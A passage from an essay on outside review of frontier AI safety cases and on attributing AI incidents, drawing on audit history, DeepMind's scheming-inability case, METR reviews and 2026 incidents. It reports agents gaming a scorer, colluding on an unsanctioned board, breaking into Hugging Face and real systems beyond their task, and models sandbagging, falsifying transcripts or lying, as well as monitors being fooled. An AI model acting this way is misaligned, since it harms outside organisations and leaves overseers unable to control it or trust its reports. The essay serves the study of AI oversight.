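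The last figure has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, pointed out that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the cards came in, which made the following years look healthier by comparison. The same method showed an "improvement" in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading. This criticism concerns only illness, so customers may well have responded to the cards even if the cards didn't make them any safer.

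A hygiene grade is also much easier to use than an AI evaluation. Diners see it when they choose where to eat and can compare it with the grade next door. An outside evaluator's findings about a frontier model are more likely to be in a long system card, which few of the model's users will open.

The other example concerns the reputation of the checker. Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in late 2001, and had also earned large consulting fees from it. In January 2002 Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed many documents about Enron. Chaney and Philipich (2002) found in *Shredded Reputation* that the share prices of Andersen's other large clients fell by about 2% on average over the next three days, after allowing for movements in the wider market. Share prices fell further for clients of the Houston office, which had handled Enron.

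Those clients had no part in the shredding, so if investors marked them down because they no longer trusted Andersen's audits, those audits must have carried some weight with investors before. Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008) disputed that explanation in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*. They argued that other news at the time, affecting industries where Andersen had many clients, could explain the fall. Even if lost trust did cause it, the evidence comes from investors, who have money at stake and follow company news for a living. Most people who might be harmed by an AI system are much less able to notice that an evaluator has lost its credibility.

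### Comfort without safety

If people do respond to checks, bad checks become more dangerous. Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, made the classic case for this concern in *The Audit Society* (1997). He wrote about Britain, where auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities.

Power argues that because auditors can rarely inspect a complicated activity directly, they check the organisation's own controls, such as its procedures, records and sign-offs. The organisation learns what auditors look for and produces more of it, which may have little to do with doing the job well. The auditors then issue a clean report, which reassures people. Because nobody has a clear measure of what a good audit would have found, a useless one can go unnoticed for years. When a scandal exposes it, people tend to blame the particular auditor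 and demand more auditing. Power called these exercises "rituals of verification".

An evaluator could confirm that an AI company has written a safety case, that the right managers have signed it, and that staff have completed every test on the list, without finding out whether the company's software agent would leak data. The label experiments suggest that many people would still be reassured.

Power's objection is a good reason to distrust an evaluator that can show only its procedures. But outside checks can still be useful, because people can test whether an evaluator's verdicts reflect how safe a system is. They can give it a system with faults they already know about and see how many it finds. This test would clearly distinguish a good evaluator from a useless one, even if both issued identical labels.

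Testing the evaluators might also become a ritual, particularly if every evaluator passes. The test is useful to the public only if a bad evaluator would fail it and people hear about it when one does.

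## How an outside reviewer tests a safety case before deployment

A useful reviewer reads a safety case's argument and tries to find flaws in it, because confirming that the document exists and has the right signatures reveals almost nothing about the system. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) did this with a case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also documented their method so that other reviewers could follow it.

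The review was a practice exercise that appeared in April 2026, after DeepMind had published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025. But a reviewer could take the same steps before a release.

Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four months of full-time work for one person. Between them they knew safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers relied on published documents. They set out to show that the system was not safe, which is a good way to counter the confirmation bias of people who wrote the case hoping to show that it was.

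### DeepMind's argument

A model is scheming if it covertly pursues goals that conflict with what its developer intended. It is very hard to prove that a model has no such goals, so DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't do severe harm by scheming even if it had them. Barrett and colleagues describe an argument with two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of a top human and at least basic situational awareness.
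2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks one or the other.

Stealth here is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's understanding of what it is and what is happening around it, such as whether anyone is monitoring it. If both premises are true, the conclusion follows, just as a burglar who needs both a key and an alarm code can't get in with only one of them.

DeepMind supported the claim about what harm requires with published research and threat modelling, which means working out how an attack might go. It supported the claim about Gemini with one set of tests for stealth and another for situational awareness. Each set of tests was a separate branch of the case, and DeepMind needed only one branch to succeed.

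The reviewers thought the case was unusually explicit about its structure and some of its weaknesses. They also praised DeepMind for releasing the tests.

### What is the case for, and what does it cover?

A reviewer can't judge whether a safety case is good enough without knowing what decision it is meant to support. Barrett and colleagues read DeepMind's safety case alongside the model card and the company's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks. They still couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy the model or had written it as exploratory research.

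The reviewers judged the safety case as if it supported a deployment decision. That was reasonable for a rehearsal, but DeepMind deserves less blame for what was missing, because nobody expects a research paper to contain a full hazard analysis. Many of the findings are best read as a list of what the case would need before anyone relied on it.

The reviewers then tried to work out exactly what DeepMind was claiming. The main claim was about "severe harm", which the paper never defined. Elsewhere DeepMind had described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left it to society to decide which ones qualify. The reviewers replied that society has reached no such consensus, so the company has to say what scale of harm it means. To continue the review, they set their own threshold of a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000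 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

The safety case also defined the system vaguely. "AI model" could mean the language model alone, or the model together with its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. This matters because a model that fails a stealth test with an empty memory might do better with weeks of accumulated notes. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few teams at DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and is responsible for Android, Chrome, Search and Gmail.

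A safety case should also state when it stops being valid. According to the model card, if a model stays below an alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next round of testing will stay below the corresponding danger level. The reviewers were uneasy about this because developers are trying to give models some of the abilities that the case says are missing, such as understanding their own situation, which makes them more useful assistants. They wanted DeepMind to say what observed behaviour would invalidate the case.

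### Finding other routes to harm

A reviewer who starts from the developer's list of dangers will probably miss whatever the developer missed. Barrett and colleagues brainstormed their own list and worked out four routes to harm in detail. They recommend that each reviewer assess the risks alone before the group discusses them, so that one person's ideas don't determine what everyone considers.

In some routes to disaster, the model does the damage directly, because it acts on bad goals or because people use it for things it can't do safely. In others, the current model only weakens the company's defences, and a later model exploits the weakness. This might happen without any scheming, for example if staff come to rely on AI so much that they stop checking its work. A test of whether the current model can cause a disaster by itself would not detect that problem.

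The list also helps a reviewer decide how much evidence to demand. Barrett and colleagues used a car-industry scheme based on how severe the harm could be, how often people are exposed to the danger, and whether anyone could control the situation. For Gemini, the harm was severe by definition, exposure could be high if Google used the model in products like Search, and control was uncertain. They concluded that the case needed to meet a very high standard. The published paper had no such analysis, and the reviewers did not have access to any that DeepMind may have done internally.

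### Testing each inference

Two of the reviewers checked every step of the argument for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that the step holds. Each took one branch, and then they criticised each other's work.

The most vulnerable claim turned out to be that causing severe harm requires the stealth of a top human. DeepMind based it on a claim about people: "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". If ordinary supervision stops all but the most skilled human saboteurs, an AI under similar supervision would need similar skill to get past it.

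The reviewers looked for cases in which people under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm, and they discuss two. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent over four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Neither incident required stealth, because in each case a single bad change reached a system where it could do enormous damage and the usual checks didn't stop it.

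Knight Capital's $460 million loss is less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, so it is a weaker example than it looks. The CrowdStrike outage easily exceeds the threshold. DeepMind could still object that both were accidents, while its claim was about sabotage. That would be a fair reading of the original argument, but the premise would still fail. If an honest mistake can get through the checks, so can a deliberate flaw that looks like one, and writing such a flaw may require much less stealth than the best humans are capable of. The saboteur might well be caught afterwards, but that helps little if the harm is irreversible.

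The supporting evidence was also weaker than its labels implied. DeepMind described its evidence for the claim about human oversight as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph that made an intuitive comparison with employees. For the claim that a dangerous model needs basic situational awareness, DeepMind cited expert consensus and two sources. The reviewers thought these showed that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, but not that "basic" was the right minimum.

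Barrett and colleagues also list many departures from Claims, Arguments, Evidence, a standard format for safety cases. These are less important than a missing definition, which could hide a real danger, because a badly formatted argument may still be correct. The team was also partly judging DeepMind by one of its own members' rules, since Bloomfield co-wrote both the guidance on the format and Assurance 2.0, the review method the team applied.

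### Weighing the test results

For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, which is the comparison used in Bayes' theorem. They used verbal grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, rather than publish numbers. The probabilities would have been highly subjective, and the tests overlapped too much to count as separate pieces of evidence.

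The reviewers considered whether the tests were a reasonable stand-in for the ability in question, whether Gemini clearly did badly on them, and whether doing badly on them implies that the model would also fail in real use.

The safety case needed to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the stealth to cause trouble in deployment and lacked the underlying ability for situational awareness, but the tests supported those claims only weakly. They gave moderate support to two narrower claims, that the model didn't robustly show top human stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed and that it didn't reliably show the specific situational awareness behaviours tested.

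Having two branches may add little assurance, because both sets of tests could fail for the same reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that the stealth tests missed a real ability and a 10% chance that the situational awareness tests did. If the two errors are unrelated, the chance that Gemini has both abilities is 1%. But a model might deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that sandbagged one set of tests would probably sandbag the other, and the chance that it has both abilities could then be close to 10%. Barrett and colleagues point out that DeepMind offered no proof that Gemini wasn't sandbagging.

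The two people who did the weighing found it a valuable discipline but said the output wasn't directly useful. They recommend it to reviewers with time to spare.

### Building the case against

It can be hard to tell which doubts in a long list matter. Barrett and colleagues therefore turned the most promising ones into three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case fails.

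One objection is to the safety case's reliance on tests. The specific concerns are the sandbagging problem, the narrow range of situational awareness tests, the overlap between the stealth tests, and the uncertainty about what tools and memory the deployed model would have. A much more general concern is that observing an opaque model's behavior can never, on its own, provide enough assurance for a decision this critical, however many tests the developer runs.

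Another objection is to the safety case's reliance on human oversight. DeepMind compared the model to an employee, but a model works at the speed of a computer, and a thousand copies of it can all make the same mistake at once. It can also produce more work than people can realistically check, and the people checking it get tired, become used to false alarms and learn to trust the machine.

The remaining objection is that DeepMind examined only the product. In aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, organisations must also provide evidence about themselves, such as how they develop the product and manage changes. A test covers only the version tested, while good processes give some reason to think that later versions will also be safe. Michael Power would reply that organisations learn to manufacture evidence about their processes, so a reviewer would need evidence about both the product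 and the organisation.

### The doubt that remains

Every safety case leaves some doubts unresolved, and the developer should say how large they are and why it accepts them. DeepMind listed several defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) but said the case would still hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind considered the remaining risk acceptable, but they found no estimate of that risk or explanation for accepting it. They didn't estimate their own confidence in the case either, because they thought an estimate would be meaningless unless the argument was sound.

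The reviewers concluded that DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, as published, did not justify a deployment decision with this much at stake. They did not conclude that the model was dangerous, since they had not tested it and a bad argument can have a true conclusion. They said the gaps in the case reflected the state of the field rather than a fault peculiar to DeepMind.

The reviewers assessed the safety case as published, and much of what they found was missing information. They usually couldn't tell whether DeepMind had not done the work or had not released it. They spent part of their four months reconstructing analyses that the company may already have had. They say that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents.

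### Reviewing with inside information

METR has had closer contact in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, a series that began with a practice run. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued on the company's behalf that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of its models acting on bad goals in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. METR received a draft about ten weeks before the report and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) both came out on 28 October.

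Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review, and unpublished data from its alignment tests. METR also sent the company a list of assumptions to confirm, including that Anthropic hadn't trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability. METR then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, which could reveal whether any of those answers were misleading. It managed to interview only one employee before publication, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

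The list of assumptions led to an important correction. Models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic partly relied on reading that reasoning to detect bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down suspicious thoughts, it may learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, so it revised parts of its report.

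This is a much stronger argument for outside review than a long list of missing definitions, because no reader of a published report could have found it and Anthropic apparently didn't know it until someone asked.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from the models in question, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, was very low. It agreed that each of the nine routes to harm in the report contributed little. But it disputed some of the reasoning:

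- Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought that noticing a test, or having a bad goal, might be simple enough to need no written reasoning at all.
- METR therefore thought that Anthropic had overstated its ability to rule out evaluation awareness as a problem for its alignment tests.
- Anthropic didn't explain how it had worked out the difficulty of sabotaging its safety research or poisoning its training data. If the company took no precautions, METR said, current systems might conceivably manage it.

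An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, after Anthropic fixed some of the problems and METR found a few new ones.

Even with the access it had, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, after adjusting for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

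### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and again doubted that the alignment tests were sensitive enough. This time it pointed to mild examples of misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested that they might have missed others.

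METR also said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is good evidence, but it isn't available before deployment, so someone approving the release in advance would have had only the weaker part of the case.

The gap between argument and conclusion was wider in May, when METR reviewed Anthropic's claims about automated research and development. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR still agreed with it because of evidence that had emerged since Anthropic wrote the report.

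An outside reviewer may repeatedly reject a company's reasons but still accept its conclusion. In the 2025 review, METR said it wasn't too worried about flaws in the alignment tests, partly because Opus 4 had very limited capabilities. That reason becomes weaker as new models become more capable. Pointing out a bad argument while the conclusion is still true gives the company time to find a better argument before it needs one.

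The amount of access has varied since then. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report of August 2026, and they called their October review relatively lightweight. For its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR drew on extensive internal data and this time partly disagreed with the verdict. METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

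Outsiders can't easily judge who is right about the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which supplied the evidence for the review, says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would have shown competitors how to speed up. By contrast, anyone can compare Barrett and colleagues' criticisms with DeepMind's published paper.

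### When should the review happen?

METR's verdict on the July models came out on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR's investigation took 11 weeks, and that Anthropic finished training two newer models between August and October. METR's findings were useful, but they came too late to affect how Anthropic used the July models over the summer.

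Reviewing each model just before its public release would not have solved this, because the newer models were for internal use and Anthropic had not released them. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished version come too late for risks that arise in training and internal use. METR has held a similar view for some time, and its *Updates* list includes a January 2025 post on why testing before deployment is not an adequate way to manage AI risk. AI agents attacked outside organisations during tests in summer 2026, which makes this view very hard to dispute.

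Earlier review should also make problems cheaper to fix. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, recommend checks throughout a system's life for this reason. They tested their method on a tool that tags business documents and another that allocates housing assistance, so they haven't shown how much a frontier developer would save. But a company that has spent months training a model would understandably be reluctant to hear that it should have trained it differently.

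The main drawback of earlier review is the time it takes. Four person-months of work costs little compared with training a frontier model, but it covered only one round of criticism of one published paper. If each of the three models that Anthropic finished between July and October needed its own 11-week assessment, that would be 33 weeks of work in about four months. Anthropic would have to wait, or METR would need several teams. A company that waits while its competitors don't may lose its lead, and few people have the skills to staff those teams.

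An early review also has less to go on. When OpenAI writes a safety case before a major reinforcement learning run, a practice Altman described in September 2026, the model it covers does not exist yet, so a reviewer can't test it. The reviewer can examine forecasts of the model's capabilities, tests of its predecessor, and the company's plans for containing the model and stopping the run if something goes wrong. The forecasts may be wrong, and a case that was sound at the start of the run could be out of date by the end, so someone has to review it again.

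Much of a safety case doesn't depend on the particular model, so reviewers can check months before deployment whether a company has defined severe harm, considered the right routes to it, and built monitoring that works. METR (2026) reported in June that one of its researchers had spent weeks inside Anthropic, posing as a misbehaving AI and trying to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming, as they could with an AI. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

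That experiment directly tested the kind of assumption about oversight that DeepMind had supported with an analogy, and it could be run before a model was finished. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI that also revealed new vulnerabilities.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the result of a pilot with several developers, recommends that the whole industry adopt regular outside assessments of the risks from using AI internally. METR admits that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. A regular schedule would suit the slow parts of a review, but a model can improve a lot between visits, so developers would still need to call reviewers back before starting an unusually large training run or giving a new model access to important internal systems. Reviewers would also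 need to run short tests on the final version of the model, because training can produce behaviour that nobody predicted.

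## Telling an implementation error from unexpected model behaviour

Suppose the company's software agent passes its review, and three months after deployment some of the company's data turns up on a site that isn't on the approved list. Someone may have set up the gateway wrongly, or the agent may have found a way around a working gateway. The company needs to know which, because a wrong setting affects one installation and may take an afternoon to fix, while a tendency in the model is present in every copy, including those other companies use.

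The people involved are not the best source on whether a failure came from an implementation error or from the model. They have to reconstruct what they meant to build when they already know what went wrong. They also have a stake in the answer, since a developer would usually prefer the fault to lie in a setting rather than the model, while a contractor who chose the setting would prefer it to lie in the model.

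A review before deployment leaves a dated record made before anyone knew what would fail. For the agent, that record would include the model version, the gateway's configuration file, and the company's assumptions, for example that no approved site forwards data elsewhere and that staff use the agent only for maintenance. It would also include what the company expected the agent to do when the gateway refused a request, such as give up or ask a person. The evaluator should keep a copy, because the record is much weaker evidence if the company can quietly edit it.

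*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* asks developers for most of this so that reviewers can judge the argument, but an investigator would need it too. DeepMind defined its system so vaguely that if Gemini had later done harm using long-term memory, nobody could have said whether the safety case covered it. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the case covered a person misusing a scheming model, so people could have disagreed about whether such an incident refuted the case or fell outside it.

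### Five causes

An investigator who compares a failure with the record may find any of these:

- Implementation error: the system as built, configured or tested differs from the one in the safety case. For example, an engineer connected one of the agent's machines directly to the internet by mistake.
- Unexpected model behaviour: the company set everything up as described, and the model did something that the safety case had ruled out. The agent looked for a way past the gateway and found one.
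- A gap in the argument: the setup was right and the model did nothing that the case had ruled out, but the reasoning had a hole in it. An approved site had been forwarding data to other sites all along.
- A changed environment: the argument was sound when the company made it, and then conditions changed. The approved site started forwarding data in the second month.
- An evaluator's mistake: the evaluator passed something it should have caught, say because it read the configuration of a test gateway instead of the real one.

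When data leaks, an evaluator's mistake is usually a failure to prevent the leak, which has some other cause. But when the evaluator runs the test itself, its mistake can cause the leak directly.

These questions separate the causes, and it helps to ask them in order:

1. Does the system that failed match the one in the record? If it doesn't, there was an implementation error.
2. Have the conditions changed since the company wrote down its assumptions? If they have, the environment is a suspect.
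3. Did the model do anything that the safety case had ruled out? If it did, and the setup was right, this is unexpected model behaviour.
4. If the model did nothing of the kind, which step of the argument was false from the start?
5. Could the evaluator have found the problem with the access it had?

Investigators check the settings first because they are easier to check than the model's behaviour, and because that behaviour contradicts the safety case only if the system was set up as the safety case describes. For example, if a gateway was missing, the agent can't have bypassed it. An investigator who finds a wrong setting should still ask the remaining questions, since the model may also have misbehaved.

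An evaluator can attribute a failure to unexpected model behaviour only if the safety case ruled that behaviour out. If a company never said what its agent would do after a refusal, nothing the agent does at that point can contradict the safety case, and every failure counts as a gap in the argument. If the safety case is vague enough, evaluators would never attribute a failure to the model.

### How a check moves suspicion

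Sometimes the evidence has gone by the time anyone looks, and the investigator has to work with probabilities. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A safeguard fails in 5% of cases if someone installed it wrongly and in 0.5% if they installed it correctly. Nobody checks the installations, and 20% of them are wrong. After a failure, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the installation was wrong:

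0.20 × 0.05 / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.005) = 0.010 / 0.014 = 71%

Now suppose that an independent check before deployment cuts the share of wrong installations to 2%. The same calculation gives 0.001 / 0.0059, or 17%. With 10,000 installations, the numbers look like this:

| | Failures with a wrong installation | Failures with a correct installation | Share with a wrong installation |
|---|---|---|---|
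| No check | 100 (of 2,000) | 40 (of 8,000) | 71% |
| After the check | 10 (of 200) | 49 (of 9,800) | 17% |

The check prevents more than half of the failures and changes the likely cause of the rest. If a safeguard fails without having been checked, the sensible first guess is that someone installed it badly. The check makes the model a more likely cause, but the 83% of remaining failures that aren't installation errors also include gaps in the argument and changes in the environment.

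The result depends on how good the check is. If a careless evaluator leaves 10% of installations wrong after the check, the figure is 53%, which is close to even odds.

A safeguard that was installed wrongly also didn't necessarily fail for that reason. Correctly installed safeguards fail 0.5% of the time too, so about 10 of the 100 failures in the top row would probably have happened anyway. Wrong installation therefore caused about 90 of the 140 failures, or 64%.

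### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a set of hard hacking tasks that measures how well a model can break into software. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it, with weaker safeguards than its public products, to find out what the models could do. The agents used the internet and contacted one another without permission, and over several days some of them broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

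OpenAI mostly blamed the models and how it had trained them. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) identifies four patterns of misalignment: the agents cheated to earn reward, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without authorisation, and adopted goals from one another. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the company concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

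METR and Redwood Research published their own findings on the same day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack on another company. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They believed it would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, and they wanted to defeat that check, but OpenAI's version didn't have one.

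A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's post-mortem said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). But METR found that agents had joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside the scope of their task.

At least three of the five causes seem to apply. The test contained an implementation error, because some of its tasks were impossible, which ExploitGym's makers had not intended. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

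The argument also had a gap, because the agents shared an internal service that, as METR understands it, was not explicitly designed to keep users apart. OpenAI had apparently installed what it intended to, but was wrong to think that this would isolate the agents.

The models' behaviour went against OpenAI's instructions, but whether it was unexpected depends on whose expectations count. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents' activity caused an outage, and its repairs happened to wipe the message board. The leaders who handled that incident didn't know about the board or grasp what it meant, so the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

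There was also an outside record, though a very general one. By June, METR had concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also thought they couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation. This assessment held up quite well. The agents continued for more than a week while nobody was looking for them, and OpenAI linked them to Hugging Face within a day of the alert that prompted it to investigate.

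METR's assessment makes it hard to claim that nobody could have foreseen the attack, but it can't show whether OpenAI had built this test as planned. Outsiders know the plan mainly from what OpenAI wrote after the attack. A safety case that an evaluator had read in June would have been much better evidence of what was planned.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company responded to the news by reviewing 141,006 test runs from its own records, and found six in which a model had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. The models got into three organisations, and four of the six runs hit the same one. The earliest cases dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed the break-ins.

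In these tests from Irregular, an outside evaluation partner, the model had to break into a fictional target. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access. The machines did have internet access because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company knew until July.

This was a very clear implementation error, because the prompt is a dated statement of the intended setup and it contradicts the setup the models actually had. The mistake was an evaluator's, since Irregular provided the environment, although Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. Anthropic had the prompt all along and could have compared it with the machines before the first run. It admits that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests would have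 helped reveal the problem sooner.

Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software around the model. Its own account of the three models makes this a bit too tidy:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system it was attacking was real, and carried on. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
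- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malware to a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it. Early on, the model had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Anthropic said that the lengths it went to fell short of ideal behaviour.
- An internal research model broke into one company's application, later concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

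Anthropic warned against reading much into the comparison, because the models faced different scenarios. Still, a misconfiguration doesn't explain why a model would keep attacking after identifying its target as real.

The company arranged for METR to review the incidents and proposed giving it all the transcripts and some ability to run the models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported in early October that the review was under way, but a list of METR's posts up to 5 November doesn't include the result. Until the result is published, "operational failure" is the developer's own assessment of its model.

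Meta also said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios. The public can learn from such an announcement that something failed, but an investigator would need to know what the test environment was supposed to allow before explaining why. Comparing developers that had used the same contractor would also help. If different companies' models got out of similar environments in similar ways, an investigator would first suspect the environments.

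### Six days at OpenAI

The METR and Redwood investigation is the most detailed outside account of any of these incidents. Two people from METR and one from Redwood, under contract to METR, carried it out. They originally had two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, for six days in total.

The extra visits gave the investigators much more evidence. On the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of an intrusion. On the last, they received 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Without the overlap, they had about 1,300 transcripts in total, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They also had a copy of the message board and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

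To check that they weren't missing much, the investigators took 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find the action that had produced each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered a bit more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Other investigators should copy this simple check because it doesn't rely on the company's word that the data are complete.

Nobody could read that much text in six days, so AI agents read most of it, and the investigators inspected selected passages. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones reported.

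The analysis agents were also too sympathetic. One described an attempt to slip malicious code past Hugging Face but didn't make clear that the attempt was deceptive. A second agent, asked to review the episode, suggested the first agent might have exaggerated, because the culprit had approval from the other agents on the message board. All of the analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that they had lied.

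The transcripts weren't wholly reliable either. About 7% contained passages that the agents had falsified. The falsifications that investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but better forgeries would have been harder to find.

All this makes the details less certain than the report's precise figures suggest. The main findings are more certain because they are based on thousands of messages as well as the transcripts.

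The scope of the investigation makes it harder to tell the causes apart than the unreliable readers do. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. These questions did not cover whether the safeguards were effective or how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and they had no access to the model that did most of the damage, which OpenAI had locked away. They could establish that the agents misbehaved, but for most of the other causes the public has only OpenAI's account.

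On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published an outline of how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. They would examine transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. They would also consider whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agreement left out the training conditions and these last two questions.

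METR's October proposal is to assess alignment more generally, whether or not an incident has happened. Mother Jones describes it as an attempt to work out the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's agents. Under the proposal, outside experts would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, including training code. Such an assessment would give later investigators an independent statement of what the models were likely to do. OpenAI said METR's role in its November pilot would be narrower than this.

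### When the setup and the model are both at fault

One objection is that the distinction is false, because a misconfiguration gives a model the opportunity to do harm and the model then takes it. In its earlier risk report, METR arranged the evidence under means, motive and opportunity, all of which a crime normally needs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) similarly treats an incident as the result of a chain of causes, including training and design choices and the conditions in which the agent works. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the breach to a malfunction of the models "due to misconfiguration of test environments", which is muddled but not exactly wrong.

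Investigators shouldn't have to pick one cause, as the objection says, but they can still separate the two. They can ask what would have happened with a correct setup and the same model, and then what would have happened with the original setup if the model had behaved as expected.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an investigator could run each combination 10,000 times and count the break-ins:

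| | Model stops when a target looks real | Model carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Internet closed | 0 | 2 |
| Internet open | 1 | 60 |

In the actual incident, the internet connection was open and the model did not stop. Closing the connection would have prevented 58 of the 60 break-ins (97%), and changing the model would have prevented 59 (98%). These figures add up to 195%, so they can't be read as shares of the blame. The developer should fix both. If closing the connection had still left 60 break-ins, the open connection would have been an error but not a cause of them.

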